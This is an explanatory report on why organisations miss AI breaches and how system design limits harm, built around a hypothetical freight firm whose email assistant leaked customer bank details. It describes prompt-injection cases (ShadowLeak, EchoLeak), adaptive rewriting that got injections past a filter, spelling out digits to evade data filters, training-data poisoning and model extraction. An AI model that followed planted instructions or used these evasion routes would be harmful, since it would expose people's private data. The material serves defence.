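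With records like these, Brackley's IT manager could have seen that the assistant opened a stranger's email and the customer file while handling the same request, which would have been a good lead. The records also include a field showing whether Microsoft detected an injection in a file or email. An empty field is only weak reassurance, because the field is also empty when the detector misses an attack.

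The supplier's records may also have gaps that the customer doesn't know about. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw that reportedly let users get Copilot to summarise files without creating an audit entry. Microsoft reportedly fixed it in August 2025 and chose not to notify customers. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that for about four weeks from late August 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log certain administrative actions, including some that concerned logging itself. A customer who searched the logs from those weeks for these actions would have found none, even if someone had taken them.

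Companies that run their own agents can record everything, but standard settings may not. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for how software records its own activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development, requires only the type of operation and the name of the AI provider in every record. It recommends including details such as the amount of text processed. Recording the text of prompts and outputs is opt-in, and the standard warns that this text is likely to contain personal data.

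Full records of Brackley's assistant would include customers' bank details and the private remarks of anyone who had emailed the sales team. The log would become a second copy of the data Brackley was trying to protect, and would be worth stealing. Brackley could restrict who reads the log, mask account numbers or delete records early, but early deletion would shorten the period a later search could cover.

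Storage adds to the cost. If each interaction contains 50 kilobytes of text, a million interactions a day produce 50 gigabytes, or 4.5 terabytes over 90 days. One-kilobyte summaries would take up a fiftieth of that. A company can also save space by storing a reference to each email instead of its text, but the reference is useless if somebody deletes the email. Some suppliers also charge for the records. Microsoft bills customers per record for auditing other companies' AI applications, and keeps those records for 180 days.

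### Rare attacks and frequent alerts

Even with complete telemetry, a company has to pick out a few attacks from a huge number of harmless interactions. Suppose its AI systems handle a million interactions a day, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless interactions. On average, it would flag about 10 attacks and 10,000 harmless interactions a day, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company would need about 100 full-time staff to check them all.

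Improving the detection rate hardly helps. A detector that caught every attack would add one real alert every ten days and still raise 10,000 false alarms a day. For half of the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to fall to about 10 a day, a rate of about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson derived a similar requirement for ordinary computer networks. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are. His hypothetical network produces a million log entries a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises them on one in 1,000, only about 2% are.

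Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. If so, even a false alarm rate of 0.001% would be too high in the example above.

False alarms also affect small companies. If Brackley's assistant handled 500 interactions a day, a 1% false alarm rate would produce five false alarms a day, which one person could easily check. But if a real attack came once a year, that person would dismiss about 1,800 false alarms for every real attack, and might well dismiss the real one too.

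A second check can remove most false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 10,000 alerts in the first example, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 100 false alarms would remain alongside nearly all the real attacks. In practice, both detectors are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless messages, such as a customer's email that asks the recipient to forward an attached form, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms.

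Measurements from a real security operations centre, where staff handle alerts, are even less favourable than the example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study that counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks, or between two and 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were alerts where the rule had worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

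Security staff often deal with that last group by writing exclusions, which stop a rule from raising alerts about activity they know to be harmless. Brackley might have a rule against emailing files to new addresses. Its staff would soon be tempted to exclude the assistant, which does this as part of its job, and the exclusion would then have hidden the leak.

Check Point's survey suggests that AI has added to the load. Of its respondents, 71% said that false alarms from their web application firewalls, which filter requests to a company's websites and applications, had increased since they adopted generative AI. Respondents could report only a slight or significant increase, no change or a decrease, so the answers don't give a false alarm rate. The rate may not have risen, since 51% of respondents also reported more traffic between programs, and more traffic produces more false alarms at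 the same rate. A web application firewall would not normally have checked the instructions sent to Brackley, because they came by email.

Only 24% of respondents said their network security tools could fully inspect AI traffic without slowing applications down. The other 76% included respondents who had limited confidence in their tools and others who knew of gaps or delays. Even a tool that can inspect every message must still distinguish attacks from legitimate traffic.

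### How well injection detectors perform

Researchers usually test detectors on data with a much higher share of attacks than real traffic has. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. If half of the samples are attacks, 99% of the alerts from the detector in the earlier example are real, but only 0.1% are real if there are 10 attacks in a million samples.

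Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors on records of agents' tool calls. One detector ranked attacked sessions above harmless ones 88% of the time, but the researchers calculated that it would raise about 12 false alerts for each real one if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack.

They also tested a monitor released by Meta, in which a language model reads an agent's actions and judges whether they serve the user's request. Its results depended heavily on the judging model and the test data. With a commercial model, it caught 88% of the attacked sessions in one benchmark and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. In a second benchmark, which included harmless sessions chosen to look suspicious, it wrongly flagged 31%. At a rate of 10 attacks in a million sessions, even the better result would mean about 38,000 false alerts and nine correct ones.

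Detectors that do well on one test may fail on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors that screen the text an agent receives from its tools, each set to a 1% false alarm rate. The detector that caught the most injections on one benchmark, 95%, caught 2% on another. Abbasi and colleagues found the same problem with detectors they trained themselves. No detector trained on only one of two benchmarks did better than chance on the other, although Meta's monitor, which was trained on neither, did well at ranking sessions.

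At their default settings, Liu's detectors flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless tool outputs. One gave its highest score to a message that only confirmed a password change. An agent usually reads several outputs per task, so these errors accumulate. Two detectors that flagged about 30% of harmless outputs would have interrupted 60% and 69% of tasks.

The best recent detector did much better, catching 82% of injections in one agent benchmark and all of them in another, with almost no false alarms at its default setting. It was trained on the kind of text that agents read. On a third benchmark, made up of emails, tables and code, it caught 38%. Liu treats all these detection rates as upper limits because the attacks in the tests did not adapt to the detector.

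"Almost no false alarms" is also a weaker result than it seems. One of Liu's detectors raised none in 1,872 harmless outputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.16% (three divided by the sample size, as for a search that finds nothing). That is 160 times the 0.001% in the earlier example. Showing that a detector meets the 0.001% standard would require testing it on about 300,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm.

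Harmless text about security is especially difficult for detectors to classify. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines catching attacks with avoiding false alarms. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. They chose these prompts to be hard, so the result does not predict the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic, but it suggests that an email from Brackley's IT manager warning staff about prompt injection might set off the alarm.

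### Breaches that leave little trace at the victim

In some attacks, the events that would reveal the breach happen on another organisation's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Hidden instructions in an email could make Deep Research find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. Because it sent the data from the supplier's servers, the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in August. There is no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

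An attacker can poison training data before any monitoring starts. Suppose Brackley buys a model that suggests freight prices, and somebody has altered the training data so that the model undercharges on one route. Brackley's telemetry would show a salesperson asking for a price and the model giving one, as intended. Evidence of the tampering would be in the training data, which the supplier holds, and only if the supplier had kept a history of changes. In the sabotage case that Grosse and colleagues recorded, the culprits were data labellers, so their access would also have looked normal.

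In Check Point's survey, only 7% of organisations said they always scan AI models for vulnerabilities or malicious code before using them. A scan for malicious code would not detect a wrong price that a model has learned, because the error is not a program hidden inside the model.

An attacker can also copy a model through its interface by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. If Brackley put its pricing model on its website, a rival could request 50,000 quotes and build a fair imitation. The rival would take no files, and each request would look like a customer's. Brackley could set an alert for unusually heavy use, but a large customer comparing routes might trigger it too. The rival would train the imitation on its own computers, so Brackley might first suspect the copying when the rival's prices started to match Brackley's.

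### When AI activity is easier to record

There is a good argument that AI agents should be easier to monitor than people. When a clerk emails a file to a stranger, no log records the reason, but an agent's instructions, the material it reads and its tool calls are mostly text, which a company can store and search. Abbasi and colleagues note that a hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so its tool calls are a natural place to look for evidence.

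With full records, Brackley's manager could have searched for the outside address and found the planted instructions in the session where it appeared. The manager could also have repeated the assistant's decision, which is not possible with a clerk's, by giving it the same email in a test account to see whether it sent the file again.

Brackley has this advantage only if it knows that the agent exists, which rules out shadow AI, and records the text itself or gets it from the supplier before anyone deletes it. The assistant also needs its own identity. If it acts under the salesperson's account, the mail log can't show which of them sent the file.

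Good records also help investigators more than they help monitoring systems. An investigator starts with a lead, such as a customer's complaint, and follows it through the records. A monitoring system must pick which of the day's interactions to flag without a lead, so the base-rate problem remains however complete the records are.

Text records do make some narrow rules possible. Brackley could raise an alert whenever the assistant sends bank details to an address that the salesperson's request did not mention. This rule could have far fewer false alarms than a general injection detector, because it checks for one rare action instead of classifying messages as malicious or harmless. But it covers only that action, so it would have caught Brackley's leak and missed EchoLeak, where the data left in a web request instead of an email.

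## Why organisations do not look

Brackley Freight neither searched for breaches nor monitored for them before its customer rang. It may have been unable to look, or never have thought of it. It may also have decided that looking was not worth the cost, or have preferred not to know. These four conditions call for different remedies:

| Condition | What it would mean at Brackley | Likely survey answer | What might change it |
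|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot look | The assistant's supplier keeps the prompts and will not share them | "Don't know" | Access to records, or skilled help |
| Does not think to look | Nobody there has heard of prompt injection | "No" | Information, or a breach at a similar company |
| Has decided that looking is not worth the cost | The manager reckons that two weeks with the mail logs would cost more than a leak | "No" or "don't know" | Cheaper searches, or more to lose |
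| Prefers not to know | The manager suspects a leak but would have to tell customers | "No" or "don't know" | Different legal duties |

Companies in different conditions can give the same survey answer, so researchers can rarely tell from a "no" or a "don't know" which condition applies. They would learn more by offering companies a free search. Most companies in the first three conditions should accept, while one that prefers not to know would decline, or accept only if nobody had to report the results. Some companies would also refuse because they don't want strangers in their systems. None of the surveys discussed here included such an offer.

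### Companies that cannot look

The best description of companies that lack the means to look for AI breaches is an old paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper also gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by adding the three that gave no usable answer.) The researchers called these systems "illegible" to security analysts, who could not see how they were operating.

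More recent surveys mostly record that companies don't know what is happening, without recording whether they tried to find out. In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 17.6% of respondents did not know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. Some of them may have tried to find out and failed, while others may never have looked.

Companies that depend on a supplier's records could ask for them, but few seem to do so. DSIT found in the UK government's latest survey that 15% of businesses reviewed the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Most of the rest probably don't know what their AI supplier records, so they can't yet tell whether they could look for a breach.

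### Companies that do not think to look

DSIT also found that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage AI risks, which is about 7% of all businesses. The 69% not using or considering AI presumably see no reason to look for AI breaches, although some of them must have staff who use chatbots without telling them.

DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) asked businesses for their reasons. IFF Research telephoned 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 that already used it, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure.

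The later figure of 24% is not directly comparable with the earlier 40% because it includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet. If businesses that were still planning to use AI in the 2024 survey are counted as having no practices, its figure drops to 27%. The 2024 survey also over-represented larger businesses, and DSIT warns that the results do not represent businesses in general. The two surveys therefore provide little evidence of a change in either direction.

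About 140 businesses in the 2024 survey had no AI security practices or did not intend to have any. Their main reasons fit different conditions:

| Reason | Share | Condition it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Had not considered it, or did not know enough | 14% | Does not think to look |
| Do not use AI for anything sensitive | 14% | Has decided it is not worth the cost |
| Do not use AI widely enough | 11% | Has decided it is not worth the cost |
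| General security practices already cover it | 10% | May be looking by other means |

This is the closest any of the surveys comes to separating the conditions. More businesses gave a reason that sounds like a decision (25%, if nobody gave both) than said they had not thought about it. But some respondents may have made up their reason on the spot, when an interviewer asked about something they had never considered. No business in the table said it preferred not to know, but few people would tell a government survey that.

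Even businesses with AI security practices were not necessarily looking for breaches. When IFF Research asked what the practices were or would be, 27% mentioned firewalls for AI and 19% mentioned keeping personal data from third parties. Only 5% named a tool for detecting attacks, and 29% didn't know.

Some companies leave AI security to their suppliers. One organisation told Kumar and colleagues that it bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. Many security analysts also assumed that popular software for building models was already secure against attack. In the 2024 UK survey, 39% of businesses did not expect AI companies to build in any specific security features, and another 33% were unsure. A supplier could therefore satisfy most of these customers without giving them any records.

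### How finding nothing keeps expectations low

An analyst told Kumar and colleagues that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. That was a reasonable assessment in 2020, and Mandiant's investigations suggest that ordinary methods still accounted for most serious intrusions in 2025. But only six of the 28 organisations in the study were ready to assign staff to the problem, so the others would have had difficulty noticing if such attacks had become a greater threat.

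Two years later, Grosse and colleagues found that 49.6% of practitioners thought an attack on their AI in the next 12 months unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Practitioners who called a particular attack irrelevant usually had a reason. For poisoning, the most common was that outsiders could not reach the training data, and others doubted that anyone would bother. These are sensible arguments about outsiders, but the same survey also reported data labellers sabotaging their own work, which these arguments would not have ruled out.

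Practitioners whose AI had been circumvented reported more defences, as did those who expected an attack. Grosse and colleagues counted up to seven kinds of defence, including documentation and incident response plans. Companies may start protecting themselves after a bad experience, or companies with more defences may notice more attacks. The survey can't separate the two explanations. Organisations that had used AI for longer also had more defences, but larger organisations did not.

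A company that expects no attacks has little reason to look for them. If it doesn't look, it finds none, and its manager may take this as confirmation that there were none. Suppose Brackley's manager thinks AI breaches are equally likely to be common (a 50% chance of one each year) or rare (a 5% chance). Three years pass without a known breach. If the manager assumes that Brackley would have noticed 90% of breaches, the probability that they are common falls from 50% to 16%. If Brackley would really have noticed only 5%, the correct figure is 48%, so those three years should hardly have changed the manager's estimate.

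The manager reasons correctly from the quiet years but assumes the wrong detection rate. Each further quiet year compounds the mistake by lowering the estimated number of breaches, which weakens the case for spending money on detection. An outsider can reveal the mistake, as Brackley's customer did, and so can the company itself by staging a harmless breach. If nobody notices the test, the manager learns that the quiet years were weak evidence that breaches were rare.

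### Disputed responsibility and misplaced confidence

Even a company that expects attacks may not look for breaches if nobody is responsible for doing so. At Brackley, the sales team chose the assistant, the IT manager runs the mail server and the supplier holds the prompts, so each could assume that one of the others was watching.

HiddenLayer's second survey found that 76% of organisations had a continuing internal debate about which teams should control AI security. Its third found that 73% had internal conflict over ownership of AI security controls. With 250 respondents in each survey, the difference could easily be chance. Teams may argue because nobody wants the work, or because several want the budget that comes with it. In the second survey, 74% also said they definitely knew of an AI breach. At least half of the organisations therefore had both a debate and a known breach, so the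 debate did not stop them from finding out.

AvePoint's survey is the main evidence for misplaced confidence. According to Mitchell, 82.7% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI. Yet 72% of those who were very confident and 62% of those who were extremely confident had experienced such an incident in the previous 12 months. AvePoint suggests that confidence may itself be a sign of risk.

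The published figures don't support that suggestion, because the most confident group had fewer incidents. AvePoint would also need to show that less confident organisations had a lower rate, but it gives no figure for them. Respondents also described incidents from the past year but their current confidence, and a company that has just repaired a weakness has some reason to feel safer.

These organisations also knew about their incidents, so they had either looked or been told. AvePoint's survey can't show how many of the confident companies that found nothing had a breach, and those companies matter most here. If confidence leads companies to look less, the most confident may have missed more incidents, which could partly explain why the 62% is lower than the 72%.

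### When not looking is reasonable

A small company may be right not to search for AI breaches. For example, a ten-person design studio might use a chatbot to draft advertisements and give it no customer data. Reviewing its use of AI would cost £1,000 a year in staff time. If the annual chance of a breach is 2%, the review catches half of all breaches, and catching one saves £5,000, the expected saving is £50 a year. The review would pay for itself only if the annual chance were at least 40%.

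For Brackley, whose assistant can reach customers' bank details, the figures might be a 10% chance of a breach and a saving of £50,000. The expected saving is then £5,000, so a review costing £2,000 would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that whether a review is worthwhile depends mainly on what the AI system can reach.

Official figures on losses support the studio's decision. DSIT found that the median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and that 5% of affected businesses put the cost at £4,000 or more. Small businesses can often make cheaper improvements first. Only 47% of UK businesses use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in. A studio without it would probably gain more from turning it on than from reading chatbot logs.

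However, DSIT's cost figures cover only breaches that businesses noticed, mostly phishing attempts, and measure only the cost to the business. If a leaked file contains customers' details, the customers bear much of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will do too little to look for breaches. In 2024, 14% of businesses without practices said they used AI for nothing sensitive, but an employee with a personal chatbot account could make that untrue. Asking staff which tools they use, and what they put into them, takes about an hour and would test the assumption without a full search. The studio should ask again before it connects the chatbot to a mailbox.

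Larger companies have less excuse for not looking. Mitchell reports that in AvePoint's survey of organisations with at least 50 employees, the share that said they were taking no action on AI security concerns fell from 8.3% to 2.5% in a year. But taking action can mean writing a policy, so the other 97.5% have not necessarily looked for a breach.

### Preferring not to know

HiddenLayer's second survey found that 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared for their reputation. In the third, 53% said they had withheld a report for fear of a backlash. The rise may be due to chance, and the reason is worded differently in the two surveys. Neither announcement says who the organisations should have reported to, or whether any law required them to report.

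An organisation can withhold a report only about a breach it knows of, so these figures show reluctance to tell others rather than reluctance to find out. But an organisation that fears disclosure also has a motive for not looking. In the same survey, 85% supported mandatory disclosure, which HiddenLayer calls hypocrisy. A more charitable explanation is that a company that discloses alone may lose customers to competitors that stay silent, and a rule for everybody would reduce that disadvantage.

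The best evidence of how such fears affect investigations comes from the United States. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches of all kinds. American companies often have a lawyer direct the investigation, because legal privilege can let them withhold communications with lawyers, and with experts working for those lawyers, from an opponent in court. Recent rulings have made lawyers doubt that privilege protects a written report on the breach.

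Many lawyers therefore prefer no report. About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures are the least likely to be documented in writing.

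Some lawyers also keep the investigators' recommendations out of writing. If a report lists nine improvements and the company makes three, the other six could become evidence of negligence after the next breach. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but investigators said that lawyers often garbled it, and that IT staff had nothing in writing to support their requests for money.

These practices can also limit how far investigators look. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they were wary of suggesting tests beyond those the lawyers had asked for, because the lawyers bring them much of their work. One lawyer said approvingly that the firms he or she used "don't turn over every single rock". A company could end such an investigation knowing how one intruder got in but not whether there had been others.

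There is less evidence that fear of lawsuits stops companies from looking. Several lawyers said they softened security assessments done before any breach, or kept them in draft. But most interviewees thought the risk of deterring such assessments was more theoretical than real, because the benefits of better security far outweighed the danger of an awkward document. Schwarcz and colleagues also caution that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. It is therefore plausible that companies deliberately avoid learning about AI breaches, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

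### How a duty to report can penalise looking

Many laws require a company to report a breach once it knows about it, so a company that never finds out does not have to report it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, generally allows a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it.

Suppose that finding a leak early would save Brackley £5,000, but reporting it would cost £20,000 in lost customers and paperwork. If Brackley reports every leak it finds, as the law requires, it ends up £15,000 worse off for each one than if it had missed it. Brackley could therefore save money by not looking, without hiding any leak it knew about.

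Audits can reverse this. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an auditor finds an unreported leak, in which case Brackley must pay the £20,000 cost of disclosure anyway, plus a £50,000 fine. In general:

gain from finding a leak = saving − reporting cost + chance of audit × (reporting cost + fine)

For Brackley, that is 5,000 − 20,000 + 0.3 × 70,000, or £6,000, so looking now pays. With these figures, looking pays only if the chance of an audit is above about 21%.

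The formula follows Laube and Böhme's model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, in which companies divide a budget between production, preventing breaches and detecting them. They assume that a detected breach costs 0.9% of the budget, reporting it costs another 1.1%, and an undetected breach costs 50%. Because an undetected breach costs so much more, detection pays even when companies must report the breaches they find. But Laube and Böhme found no empirical studies to support the 50%, and it would be far too high for a leak that mainly harms a company's customers.

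Their model also suggests that a duty to report can shift spending towards prevention. Reporting more than doubles the cost of a detected breach, which makes preventing breaches more valuable. Without reporting, it is best to spend about 15% of the budget on detection and 1% on prevention. Once reporting is worthwhile, because authorities use the reports to help other companies, it is best to spend about 0.2% on detection and 16.5% on prevention. The size of this shift depends on the numbers chosen for the model, so only its direction is informative.

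In the model, higher fines for unreported breaches make companies spend more on detection but not on prevention, and companies end up spending more on detection than is best for them collectively. The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that audits are free and miss nothing, so real audits would be less effective than in the model.

An auditor who finds an unreported breach may also be unable to tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme (2015) conclude in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* that this makes it difficult to set fines at a level that benefits society. If regulators fine only proven concealment, a company can avoid a fine by not knowing about the breach, but fining every unreported breach also punishes companies that searched carefully and missed one.

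A duty to keep logs avoids part of this problem, because an auditor can check whether the logs exist without establishing what the company knew. Logs also make a later search cheaper. A company can still leave them unread, so the duty works better if auditors also ask who reviewed them and when. The logs may become evidence in a lawsuit, but a company that must keep them gains less from avoiding written records. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a related approach, in which the law would keep investigators' work confidential and companies would in return have to disclose specific forensic evidence about each breach.

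### What current laws require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, but it does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Dumbris (2026), in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved*, reported a provisional agreement in May to postpone it for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027. The amending law kept that date (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the whole act is expected to apply in 2028.

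Three American states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models:

| Law | In force | Main duty relevant here |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, for large developers |

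If a reporting deadline starts when a developer learns of an incident, it can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting, such as the weeks OpenAI took to tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach. The Illinois audits might also shorten the time to discovery, if auditors examine how developers look for incidents.

None of the three state laws would apply to Brackley, which uses AI but does not develop it. An assistant that answers sales emails is also unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU's act. If Brackley operated in Europe, it would have had to report the leaked bank details under the GDPR, but the 72 hours to do so would have started only when the customer rang, eleven weeks after the leak.

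## Limiting harm through system design

A limit on what Brackley's email assistant could open or send would have kept the customer file inside the company, even though nobody there noticed the attack. No reporting deadline could have recovered the file after eleven weeks. A simple test of architectural prevention is whether the limit still holds when no person or program recognises the attack.

| Measure at Brackley | Does it hold if nobody notices? | Reason |
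|---|---|---|
| Access limit: the assistant's account cannot open the customer file | Yes | The file server refuses every request from that account |
| Isolation: the assistant runs on a machine with no connection to the shared drive | Yes | The assistant has no route to the file |
| Human approval: a salesperson confirms each outgoing email | Partly | The email always waits, but the salesperson has to spot what is wrong with it |
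| Content filter: software removes emails that look like injections | No | An email that the filter misjudges gets through |
| Automatic block: an alert suspends the assistant | No | Without an alert, nothing happens |

A content filter fails the test even though it acts before any damage occurs, because attackers can keep rewriting an email until it gets through. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this process with a language model that repeatedly rewrote planted instructions, using only feedback on which versions had worked. One filter, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack in a standard benchmark of an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

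Human approval works better for rare actions than for frequent ones. If an AI assistant asks a salesperson to confirm 60 emails a day and one attack arrives each year, only about one request in 15,000 would be part of an attack, and by then the salesperson would probably be clicking without reading. If the assistant asked only before sending a file to a new address, perhaps once a week, the attack would be one request in 50.

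Some limits also involve a form of detection, because they have to recognise data. A ban on outgoing files that contain bank details, unlike a ban on all outgoing files, depends on software that can find those details. It doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but an attacker could still get around it by planting instructions for the assistant to spell out the digits as words.

An automatic block can be an access limit, or it can depend on detection. A mail server that rejects a file because the assistant has no permission to send one is enforcing an access limit, and any alert is a by-product. If software must first detect that the assistant is behaving abnormally, the block works only when that detection succeeds.

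### Fewer permissions

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access the task requires. Brackley's leak depended on two permissions, one to open the customer file and one to send it to a stranger, so removing either would have stopped it.

Brackley could also have kept both permissions and made them narrower. Suppose the file covers 2,000 customers, and the salesperson looks after 50 of them. If the assistant could open only those 50 records, the same attack would have exposed 50 customers instead of 2,000. If the assistant could open only the record of the customer whose email it was answering, it would have had no record to open when answering a stranger.

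Many companies give an assistant all of its user's permissions, as Brackley did. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without settling what it is authorised to do there. A salesperson may need to open the whole customer file a few times a year, but the assistant answering quote requests never does.

Even without permission to send email, the assistant could leak data in other ways. In EchoLeak, for example, the data left in a web request. An assistant that can only write drafts can still leak data if a draft links to an outside image and the mail program fetches it. Brackley would have to block those requests too.

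### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. Brackley's assistant had all three.

Meta turned this warning into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), under which an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three should act only with supervision, such as human approval.

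Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes changes to stored data. If planted text made Brackley's assistant delete invoices, no data would leave the company, but the attack would still involve all three of Meta's properties.

Brackley could follow the rule by giving up any one of the properties:

| What Brackley removes | What happens to the planted email | What Brackley loses |
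|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text: the assistant reads mail only from known customers | The assistant never sees it | Help with enquiries from new customers |
| Private data: the assistant can reach only public prices | The assistant may obey, but has no bank details to send | Answers about accounts and past orders |
| The way out: the assistant sends mail only to known addresses, or after approval | The assistant may find the file, but can't send it to the stranger unless the salesperson approves | Automatic replies to new customers |

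None of these options prevents all harm. An attacker who takes over a known customer's mailbox can get past the first. The assistant could still send abusive replies in Brackley's name under the second.

Meta also lets an agent start a new session to do work that needs the missing property. This is safe only if the new session doesn't inherit untrusted text. If one session summarises the stranger's email and a second session reads the summary with the customer file open, the instructions planted in the email may have survived in the summary.

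Meta says its rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly. It also says that some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, will be hard to fit into the rule because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta is researching whether "oversight agents" could give the approval instead. This would again rely on detection, since the overseeing model would have to recognise the attack.

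### Separating instructions from data

Brackley might reasonably want to keep all three properties, because a sales assistant is largely meant to answer strangers with information from internal files. The remaining option is to stop the assistant from following instructions in untrusted text.

Programmers once had a similar problem with databases, when attackers typed commands into web forms. They solved it by fixing the structure of each database command before adding the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because database commands have a formal grammar, which natural language lacks. The paper therefore concludes that instructions have to be separated from data outside the model.

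*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes limiting harm by using two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the summary.

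*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this design. Suppose the salesperson asks the assistant to send a quote to the address given in an email. The quarantined model has to find that address, and instructions planted in the email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan is still correct, but it sends the quote to the attacker.

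### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to address that flaw (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). It keeps Willison's two models and adds checks on the data that passes between them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It does this before anything reads the untrusted text. Suppose Brackley's salesperson types, "Reply to the latest quote request with our price." The plan might have four steps:

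| Step | Result | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the latest quote request | The email | From a stranger |
| Have the quarantined model extract the route and reply address | The route and the address | From a stranger |
| Look up the price for that route | The price | From Brackley's price list and a stranger; anyone may read it |
| Send the price to the address | An outgoing email | – |

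No step opens the customer file, and the planted instructions can't add one because the plan is already complete. A plan can include branches, such as a different lookup for refrigerated goods, but the privileged model has to write them in advance.

A separate program, the interpreter, then carries out the plan. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. The reply address came from the email, so it keeps the email's label even after the quarantined model extracts it.

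Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small program written beforehand. The policy receives the name of the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". In Willison's example, the assistant may always open an email but may send one only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user. Brackley could choose a looser policy that lets anybody receive a public price.

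The labels matter most when the plan does involve private data. If the salesperson had asked for a reply that included the customer's payment details, the plan would include opening the customer file, and the details would be labelled as readable only by Brackley's staff. If planted text then supplied a stranger's address, a policy that compares recipients with permitted readers would block the reply.

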